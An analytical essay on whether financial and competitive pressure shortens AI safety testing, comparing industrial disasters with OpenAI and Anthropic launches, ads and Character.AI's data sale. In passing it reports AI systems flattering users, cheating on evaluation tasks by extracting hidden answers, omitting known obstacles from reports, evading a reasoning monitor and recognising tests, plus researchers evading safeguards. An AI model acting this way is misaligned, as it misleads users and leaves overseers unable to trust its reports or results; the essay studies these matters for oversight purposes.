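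Postponing one analysis or test rarely looks decisive. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that each time a program accepts a schedule its engineers think unreasonable, it adds a little risk, until managers no longer know how much they have accepted. Ten independent shortcuts, each with a 0.5% chance of causing disaster, have a combined chance of about 5%. An AI developer could reach a similar total without making any decision that looked reckless, and outsiders comparing release dates might see nothing unusual.

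People had often noticed the danger but couldn't stop the work. While Columbia was in orbit, NASA staff asked three times for pictures of its wing, and the program's managers declined to get them. In a survey just before the Texas City explosion, large majorities of employees reported maintenance backlogs that were harming safety, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. Most also agreed that the refinery recognized production and budget compliance before anything else.

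The Deepwater Horizon had the opposite problem. BP, Transocean and Halliburton all had policies that let workers stop a job they thought unsafe, but nobody did so on the day of the blowout. BSEE's investigators found no evidence that the crew knew about all the warning signs, and the power to stop work is of little use to people who don't know about the danger. AI developers need to avoid both failures. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, but only if it learns about a fault in time.

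### The pressured projects that ended safely

All five cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often financial pressure leads to one. Suppose 900 of 1,000 large engineering projects are under financial pressure because they are late or over budget, and 1% of projects have a serious accident whether or not they are under pressure. Then 9 of the 10 accidents will follow financial pressure, even though it made no difference. Someone who reads only the accident reports will probably blame the pressure. To find out whether it mattered, we would have to compare the accident rate of the 900 pressured projects with that of the other 100.

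Inquiries make this problem worse because investigators look for everything that might have contributed to an accident, and they can nearly always find a tight budget. The studies of airline accidents and workplace injuries also include the safe years, so they are a better guide to how much financial pressure matters. The inquiries are more useful for explaining how that pressure can affect a decision.

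Near misses suggest that many safe projects avoided disaster by luck. Four months before the Deepwater Horizon's blowout at the Macondo well, gas surged into another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, after its crew had also declared a similar pressure test successful. The crew shut the well in time. The incident caused 11.2 days of extra work and cost Transocean more than £5 million, but its warnings never reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the MCAS software had pushed down the same plane's nose, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to switch off power to the part MCAS was moving.

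Foam came off the same part of the shuttle's tank on roughly 11 of 113 missions. Only one of those missions ended in the loss of the shuttle, so a manager who dismissed the foam would usually have seen no disaster. Disasters are rare even after bad decisions, so a string of successful AI launches is weak evidence that developers tested their models for long enough.

Organizations under strain sometimes stop work to fix safety problems. In mid-2002, technicians found faults in one shuttle during routine maintenance, four weeks before Columbia was due to fly. NASA grounded the whole fleet, although every lost week made the Node 2 date harder to meet. The board found that NASA handled those faults well, but the delay used up the remaining spare time in the schedule. Soon after flights resumed, managers postponed the foam analysis. After one such delay, an organization may be less willing to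 stop again.

BP also stopped drilling at Macondo 1,840 feet short of its target, when it was already a month late in moving the rig. Its engineers had calculated that going deeper could fracture the rock, and BP told its partners that it had to stop for reasons of "well integrity and safety." Stopping was cheaper than abandoning the well, because BP had already reached the oil, but the decision still shows that people under financial pressure don't always press on. Within two weeks, the same team had made several of the decisions that increased the risk of the blowout, so one cautious choice isn't evidence that a company is unaffected by the pressure.

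### How AI differs

We know about these decisions because public bodies had the power to investigate them. The House committee collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board took two years to produce its final report on Texas City, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), and two decades after the explosion it was still reviewing what the industry had changed. AI has no comparable independent accident investigator. Journalists, courts and lawmakers can obtain some records, but not routinely, so outsiders may never learn whether a funding round or a large bill affected a launch.

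Boeing needed a certificate from the FAA before the 737 MAX could carry passengers. Few such rules apply to frontier models, and developers mostly choose their own safety thresholds. This makes the problem Feynman described more likely, because a company in a hurry also decides how strict the criteria should be. Certification does not guarantee safety, though. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the rules, and the offshore regulator approved BP's unusually deep cement plug in less than 90 minutes. A licensing rule for AI would work only if the regulator had the expertise and political support to refuse a license.

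AI developers can also change a model after they release it, often much faster than an airline can repair a grounded fleet. This makes an early release less harmful if the first signs of trouble are mild, such as bad advice that users can ignore. A later fix doesn't help much if someone has already used the model to build a weapon. A company under financial pressure may also be more willing to launch before it finishes testing if it knows it can fix problems later.

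Frequent updates can make old test results misleading. Before the shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's last, a NASA manager's slides stated that the foam's design hadn't changed, but it had. Some of the earlier flights that seemed to show the foam was safe had therefore used a different design. An AI developer could make the same mistake by relying on safety tests of a version its customers no longer use.

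## Release speed and safety testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish how many days they spend testing a model. Most of the evidence comes from leaks and from outside evaluators who mention when they got access. One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the table, OpenAI's compute figures are plans or targets, while Anthropic's are signed commitments.

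| Launch | Time for safety tests | System card at launch? | Compute bill | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI: 1 week; outside testers: from early March | No, August 8 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 1 week | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | METR: "relatively short" | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside testers: 1 week | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
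| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR: 4 weeks | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Outside testers: 1 week | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Unknown | Yes | $1.4 trillion | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | At least $321.4 billion | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR: length unknown | Unknown | $600 billion | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | METR: length unknown | Yes | $518 billion | Unknown |
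| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AI Security Institute and Apollo Research: length unknown | Yes | $856 billion | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | METR and AI Security Institute: length unknown | Within two days | $895.4 billion | $131 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio: 22 days | Yes | $750 billion | Over $100 billion (estimate) |

The few known figures for OpenAI show that outside evaluators had one week in February 2025, four weeks that August and 22 days in late 2026. This is only weak evidence against the idea that growing bills steadily reduced testing time, because SecureBio and METR test for different things and half the entries are missing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave outside evaluators only a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so short access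 isn't limited to the company with the bigger cash problem.

Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, most outside evaluations should get at least 20 business days. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 roughly meet that standard. SecureBio had 16 weekdays before GPT-6.2 Astra's launch and received the launch candidates only 11 days before it. Longer access might delay releases, and a model can change so much over 20 business days that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets.

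Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for permission to publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

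### GPT-4o and its launch party

In spring 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework, a set of tests for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Staff squeezed those tests into one week, despite complaints, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post*, in a report the Sun Journal reprinted, that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry.

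A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave the newspaper a more favorable account, saying that a week was enough to complete the tests and that the team had rehearsed them and booked human evaluators in several cities. The team had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked. That plan let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But it could work only if a week was long enough for the testers to find the problem and for OpenAI's safety advisers, who had limited time, to understand the results. The team member admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and recalled the team agreeing not to do it again.

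The week was only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers had access to successive versions of the model from early March until late June, so some of their work came after the public launch. OpenAI held back some audio and visual features to test them for longer, but it didn't publish the system card until August, nearly three months after launch.

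The insiders blamed a date set by management, and none mentioned a bill or a funding round. OpenAI signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of AI infrastructure in the summer and fall of 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). Those contracts can't explain a rush more than a year earlier. Investors' expectations might explain it, since OpenAI raised $6.6 billion later in 2024, but nobody quoted in the article made that connection.

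### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, after speaking to eight people familiar with the matter, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the change "reckless."

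OpenAI launched its o3 and o4-mini models five days later. In comments quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR said it had tested o3 in a "relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR expected that more effort would have revealed stronger abilities. A short test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

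The comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates the decline somewhat, because a company that releases a new model every few weeks can reuse many of its tests. But o3 was a substantial advance, and the drop from six months to "days" is still large.

Former staff also criticized OpenAI for testing checkpoints (versions saved before a model is finished) and then releasing a later version. One told the newspaper this was "bad practice," according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. But small changes can greatly affect safety. The two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused 2.1% and 100% of SecureBio's dangerous requests used the same checkpoint and differed only in their safeguards.

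The reports attributed the shorter tests to competition. Like the GPT-4o launch, the shorter tests came before most of OpenAI's big compute deals. OpenAI was then valued at $300 billion and had just secured a conditional funding commitment from SoftBank, so investors may have added to the pressure, but this is only an inference.

### An update that flattered users

Two weeks after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the update came to be released.

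The new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the version because users liked it, despite the testers' unease.

Another week of the same tests probably wouldn't have changed that decision, because the problem was which evidence OpenAI allowed to stop a launch. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics look good, to add sycophancy tests, and to let volunteers try some models before launch.

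OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, softened its behavior with new instructions late on April 27, and began fully withdrawing it the next day. The quick fixes that developers rely on worked in this case, but they came after the update had reached ChatGPT's users. *Wall Street Journal* sources connected earlier and later versions of 4o with users who became delusional or manic.

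OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had looked harmless separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It didn't mention a rival, a deadline or money, but Low's text gives a possible commercial motive. OpenAI closely tracked how many daily users 4o added, and the model's popularity led engineers to keep using such feedback even though some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. This fits the idea that a company may try harder to get more use from its existing users when it wants growth, whether or not it has debt.

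### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On December 1 Altman declared a "code red," telling staff to put side projects on hold and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

People familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Verge that GPT-5.2 had been due later in December and that competitive pressure moved the launch forward, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said executives overruled employees who wanted a later date.

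Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason the model came out that week. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that business customers had already been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman's memo. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI launched a nearly finished model a week or two sooner.

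The employees who lost the argument wanted time to make the model "better," which might mean safer, faster or more accurate. Simo said that GPT-5.2 improved on its predecessors in areas such as self-harm and emotional reliance. I think the episode is good evidence that a rival's launch hurried OpenAI, but poor evidence that the company cut safety tests.

It is also the first of these episodes in which anyone brought up the compute bill. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that OpenAI might not be able to pay for its new computing contracts if competitors kept gaining on it. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, went further, writing that Altman "seems to be panicking" about this. Those are journalists' interpretations. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman prepared staff for economic headwinds in his memo, but he does not say in any published part of it that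 GPT-5.2 had to come out early to pay a supplier.

In the memo, Altman asked staff to put off work on advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). A company that urgently needed cash would be more likely to speed up that work. OpenAI seems to have been more worried about losing users, which would also hurt its revenue, but over a longer period.

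Altman's main instruction in the memo was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals," the kind of feedback that had contributed to the sycophantic update about seven months earlier. He reportedly thought that OpenAI had dealt with the worst side effects. The instruction deserves more attention than the launch date because following it might increase the risk to users even if a developer doesn't shorten any tests.

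### Six Anthropic models in five months

Anthropic released six models between June 9 and November 9, 2026, an average of one every 31 days. At that pace, giving outside testers 20 business days with each model would take nearly all the time between launches. The testing periods can overlap, but then the same experts have to test one model while preparing for the next. For at least the later part of this period, Anthropic had more than enough money to cover the coming year's compute bill, so a shortage of cash doesn't explain the pace.

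Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards to err on the side of blocking so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly," according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This approach speeds up release by annoying some customers rather than by accepting more risk, as long as nobody gets around the safeguards.

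Within days, Amazon researchers evaded some of Fable 5's restrictions, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by turning off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It described the weakness as narrow and said that other companies' models might share it. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Keegan relayed, the order followed discussions between Amazon's chief executive and government officials. As a supplier and investor, Amazon had a financial interest in Anthropic's sales. We don't know what Amazon asked for, but the episode suggests that financial backers don't always push for speed.

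Anthropic released Fable 5.1 despite raising its rating of the risk that misaligned behavior would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also says METR's findings agreed with Anthropic's own view of the model's ability to speed up AI research.

Fable 5.2 drew more disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's conclusions on biology but objected to its decision that the model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Longer testing wouldn't settle a dispute about where the threshold lies, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to settle it in its own favor.

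### OpenAI's launches in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced on September 3 that the model would go first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying users over the following days. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on October 26 with an addendum to its predecessor's system card. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra the same day, and OpenAI launched it on November 17, eight days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2. OpenAI was therefore already preparing the release two weeks before Anthropic's launch, so that launch could have affected the exact release date but not much else.

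Testing found faults in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the summary of its system card in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI noticed that the model was easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted its refusals to reduce the problem. The model was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI disclosed these results and released the model with its strongest safeguards yet. The company had enough time to find the problems, but we can't tell whether it would have spent longer fixing them if it hadn't been raising money.

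If OpenAI did launch GPT-6.2 Astra to boost its revenue, the launch didn't work. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that annualized revenue stayed near $50 billion through November, almost 20% below the company's expectations for the quarter, partly because customers were unenthusiastic about the new model. In one recent week, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its launch. Several early testers had disliked the new model. A disappointing model brings in little money even if it is released early, so a company that needs revenue also has a reason to wait until the product is good.

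The clearest sign of financial pressure came after that launch. In a memo reported on December 4, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that until the company goes public, its most important measure will be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. This measure gives more weight to money that arrives sooner, so a model launched in March scores higher than the same model launched in June, even if both eventually earn the same amount. The memo is strong evidence for premise 2, that OpenAI wants revenue sooner. But it can't explain a launch that had already happened, and it's too early to know whether it will shorten testing for the next one. In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its strongest models for safety research, even though the pause hurt its competitive position.

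### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, days after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI published Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It allows OpenAI to relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. According to Obsolete, when a reporter asked about the shorter tests, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework.

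OpenAI didn't need the clause for o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under the new version, because it judged that neither reached the "High" threshold in any category of risk. The clause matters more for models that reach that threshold, because a developer might need months to build better safeguards before a launch but could avoid much of that delay if a careless rival's release triggered the clause.

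In 2026, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had committed it to hold back a sufficiently dangerous model until the required safeguards were ready. Under the revised policy, Anthropic no longer promises to stop regardless of what other developers do. It argued that if careful companies pause while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. In return, it now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

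Both companies justified these changes by pointing to competitors, and neither cited its bills. A developer with no debt could make the same argument. But a company that needs revenue soon loses more by waiting, so a flexible rule is more useful to it. Financial pressure could therefore make a developer quicker to decide that a rival has changed the risks, even if it did not adopt the rule for financial reasons.

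### Can automated tests replace time?

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automation had made its testing more efficient, The Decoder reported. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He has since become the latest in a series of safety leaders to announce a departure.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra supports this defense, because SecureBio found the missing refusals within four days. Evaluators can learn a lot in less than a week when they already have a good test for a known danger.

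The sycophantic update is the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI's automated tests missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy, but people who talked to the model noticed something wrong. Faster tests also don't make up for experiments that a developer leaves out. Developers can estimate what a determined criminal could do with a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on specialized material. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini mentioned such a result for the older GPT-4o but gave none for newer models.

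Models can also make automated scores unreliable by cheating. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend to conclude that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

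An evaluator can run a test like this quickly, but people still have to read what the model did and decide what counts. That work gets harder if models recognize when someone is testing them, and Mowshowitz noted that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

Extra time would help with some of these problems, such as the limited effort METR could put into o3. It would help less with METR's biggest worry, which is that future models that appear to misbehave less may have learned to evade monitoring rather than become safer. METR says evaluators can't distinguish between these possibilities with a traditional pre-launch evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

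## Advertising, companion products and other ways of raising revenue faster

A developer can also earn more from a model it has already released. It can show ads, raise prices, or design the product so that people use it longer and reveal more about themselves. These changes can harm users, for example by keeping a lonely teenager talking late into the night. Tests for dangerous abilities do little to prevent this, because even a model that can't help a bioterrorist can do this kind of harm. The harm can also build up through small product changes after launch, so the release date is a poor guide to when it occurs or how serious it is.

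The way a developer charges affects what it gains when people use a model more:

| Source of revenue | What extra use brings the developer | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Higher costs and no extra revenue, unless the user upgrades | Keeping people attached so that they don't cancel |
| Advertising | More chances to show ads | Longer and more revealing conversations |
| Usage fees | A larger bill for the customer | Agents that do more work with fewer checks |

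Huxiu pointed out that when a ChatGPT subscriber who pays $20 a month doubles their use, they cost OpenAI more to serve but pay nothing extra. By contrast, a free user who sees ads becomes more valuable to OpenAI the more they use ChatGPT.

### Ads in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and considered them "a last resort" for OpenAI. He worried that they set a company's interests against its users', according to SmarterX. He later said there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users, Search Engine Land reported.

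OpenAI postponed its work on ads during the December 2025 "code red" but announced them on January 16, 2026. The test began on February 9 for American adults using the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would be clearly labeled. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, to let users turn off personalization and not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. During the test, it would show no ads to users it believed to be under 18, and none near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

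These promises are specific enough for outsiders to notice if OpenAI breaks some of them, but they leave the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company picks ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's response to earlier ads. Advertisers don't see what users tell ChatGPT, but OpenAI has a commercial reason to learn from it. People on the free plan can opt out of ads, but they then get fewer free messages a day.

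Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned the day the test began. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and that ads can help pay for it. But she objected that people had confided their medical fears and relationship problems to ChatGPT because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda," according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones wouldn't, because the ad business would give the company strong incentives to override its rules. She proposed using profits from business customers to pay for free users, or giving an independent body real power over how OpenAI uses their data.

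It is too early to say whether Hitzig was right. In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. But the company took those measurements itself, within weeks of launch, and Hitzig was worried about what would happen later. Brockman's December memo telling staff to put early revenue first is a reason to take her worry more seriously. In January the company had promised to put user trust ahead of revenue. It can still keep that promise if managers treat trust as a limit on how they may earn money, but that becomes harder when their results depend on earning it quickly.

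OpenAI's ad business reached a run rate of $1 billion a year in under 200 days, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports the latest figure, $3 billion, from OpenAI's chief financial officer. Huxiu noted that this figure was calculated by multiplying a single day's ad sales to cover a full year, and that the day was Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. OpenAI therefore earned about $8 million from ads that day, and it probably earns less on an ordinary day.

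Even at $3 billion a year, ads would provide only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue and, if all of it were profit, cover less than 7% of the cash the company expected to burn in 2026. That is at most about $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. Ads would have to bring in about $40 per user to cover the $40 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2027. The current ads do little to pay the compute bill, but a company that wanted to raise much more from them would be tempted to show more ads, target them more closely or allow them near more sensitive topics.

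### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults, saying OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults." The company planned to launch this adult mode in December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026 and then shelved it indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), based on *Financial Times* reporting, gives several reasons for the decision.

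OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers had trouble reversing that safely. When they used sexual material in training, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI's advisers warned that users might form unhealthy attachments, and one feared that ChatGPT would become a "sexy suicide coach." The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

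The system that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If it was equally inaccurate for minors, adult mode would have let in about one in ten of the minors who used ChatGPT. OpenAI also relies on age prediction to keep ads away from minors, so a similar share may see them, though an ad for a product such as hot sauce does a child much less harm than adult content.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January after she opposed adult mode. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, which she denied. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to any concerns she had raised, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*. Without more evidence, we can't conclude that OpenAI fired her for opposing a source of revenue.

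Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for adult mode, a product with "relatively small upside." So at least some of them favored the safer choice. They were also more interested in products for businesses, which might not want to buy from a company known for erotic chatbots. But the episode is a weak test of how much revenue OpenAI would give up for safety, because the investors expected adult mode to bring in little.

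### Character.AI before and after bankruptcy

Character.AI, founded in 2021 by former Google researchers, lets people create and talk to chatbots with distinct personalities. It attracted more than 20 million monthly users. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, a rare case of severe financial distress at an AI company.

The most serious alleged harm came well before the bankruptcy. Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and allegations that its chatbots had encouraged sexual conversations and discussions of self-harm with children. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company had marketed the product as harmless while knowing that it posed serious safety risks. None of these accusations is a court finding.

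Character.AI then became more cautious. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step it called more conservative than its peers'. In early 2026 it outlined better support for users who mention suicide and closer monitoring of conversations, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The lawsuits gave the company a strong reason to improve safety, and approaching financial distress evidently didn't stop it, since both changes came before the bankruptcy.

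When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it cited high costs and potential litigation. If lawsuits over an unsafe product helped to bankrupt the company, its safety problems led to its financial ones, rather than the other way round as critics describe. An early need for money could still have encouraged the company to build a product that was hard to stop using, since a young company with many devoted users can attract investors more easily. But we would need its financial records from those years to test that.

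The attempt to sell users' chats came after the bankruptcy filing. The proposed sale covered the platform and chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data also included risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information.

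The opening deal priced the platform and the data together at $10 million, or less than 50 cents per US account. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) added that the bidding company was set up the day before Character.AI chose it. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the plan.

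After the auction in early December, Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said adult users' data would move to the new owner but that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not. Excluding minors' data removed the most controversial part of the sale, and the attorneys general were quite possibly the reason for it.

A company that breaks a privacy promise risks losing its customers, but that risk matters much less to a bankrupt company that is selling its business and has creditors to pay. OpenAI is far from bankruptcy, though users who confide in ChatGPT are relying on the company both to keep its promises and to stay solvent.

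### What business customers reward

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reported. OpenAI's revenue was split roughly evenly between consumers and businesses in mid-2026, Friar said in an interview summarized in The AI Corner's *OpenAI's $122B masterclass*. Anthropic therefore has less to gain from prolonging personal conversations. Its reliance on business revenue also made it easier to promise, as it did in Super Bowl commercials in February, that Claude would not carry ads.

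A business has good reasons to avoid a model that leaks its files or deletes its database, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. This gives Anthropic an incentive to prevent accidents that its customers would notice and be harmed by. But because Anthropic charges for usage, it also earns more when it persuades customers to hand over more work. Huxiu reports that business users who didn't use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much.

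Suppose an agent does $100 of work and uses $10 of tokens per hour while running, but spends half its time waiting for a person to approve its actions. Removing the approvals doubles the developer's revenue from $5 to $10 an hour and leaves the customer $45 an hour better off. If it also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of a mistake that costs the customer $100,000, the customer's expected loss is $10 an hour, so they still gain $35 on average. But if the same mistake also does $1 million of harm to other people, their expected loss is $100 an hour. The extra work is worth only $50 an hour, so removing the approvals does more harm than good overall, even though the customer and the developer both gain.

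Customers may not even watch their own costs closely. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reports that one executive oversaw an accidental Claude bill of half a billion dollars in a month. This case is extreme, but a company that doesn't notice such a bill may also not notice what its agents are doing.

Anthropic's discounted contracts with minimum spending could add to the problem. They protect Anthropic from a fall in demand, but they make it harder for a customer to leave after a safety failure. And a customer that has already paid for tokens has a reason to find more work for its agents.

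Friar has argued that businesses should judge AI by the value of the work it completes. OpenAI has an interest in that argument, since its models are among the most expensive. If developers charged for results, they would earn nothing from wasted tokens, but an agent that rarely stopped to ask permission could still earn them more by finishing more work.

### Compute bills or ordinary profit-seeking

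OpenAI's executives have linked their search for revenue to computing costs several times. In October 2025, Stratechery asked Sam Altman who would pay for roughly $1 trillion of infrastructure deals, and he said he expected OpenAI's revenue to do so (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). That month he also defended Sora, the company's new video app, partly as a way to "make some money given all that compute need" (quoted in Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*).

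But OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026. Altman said it needed to "concentrate our compute" on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. The closure also ended a plan for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have closed the app because it had more valuable uses for the chips. If they would otherwise have sat idle, keeping Sora running would have cost little. Expensive compute can therefore push a developer away from products designed to hold people's attention, unless those products earn enough for each chip they use.

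When OpenAI launched ads, it said that its free and cheap plans require "significant infrastructure" and that ads help to fund it. This links ads to compute, but mostly to the cost of serving users, which rises as they send more messages. A company that rented all its chips by the hour would have the same reason to show ads. A fixed compute bill adds a further reason only if OpenAI would otherwise struggle to pay it.

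Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that revenue pays for the next wave of compute. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed close to $10 billion for each gigawatt of capacity. More capacity let OpenAI serve more customers, so the steady ratio doesn't show that compute bills forced it to seek revenue. Friar described the company's contracts as flexible and said that it commits money in stages as demand appears. If so, OpenAI chose much of its spending because it already expected to earn more.

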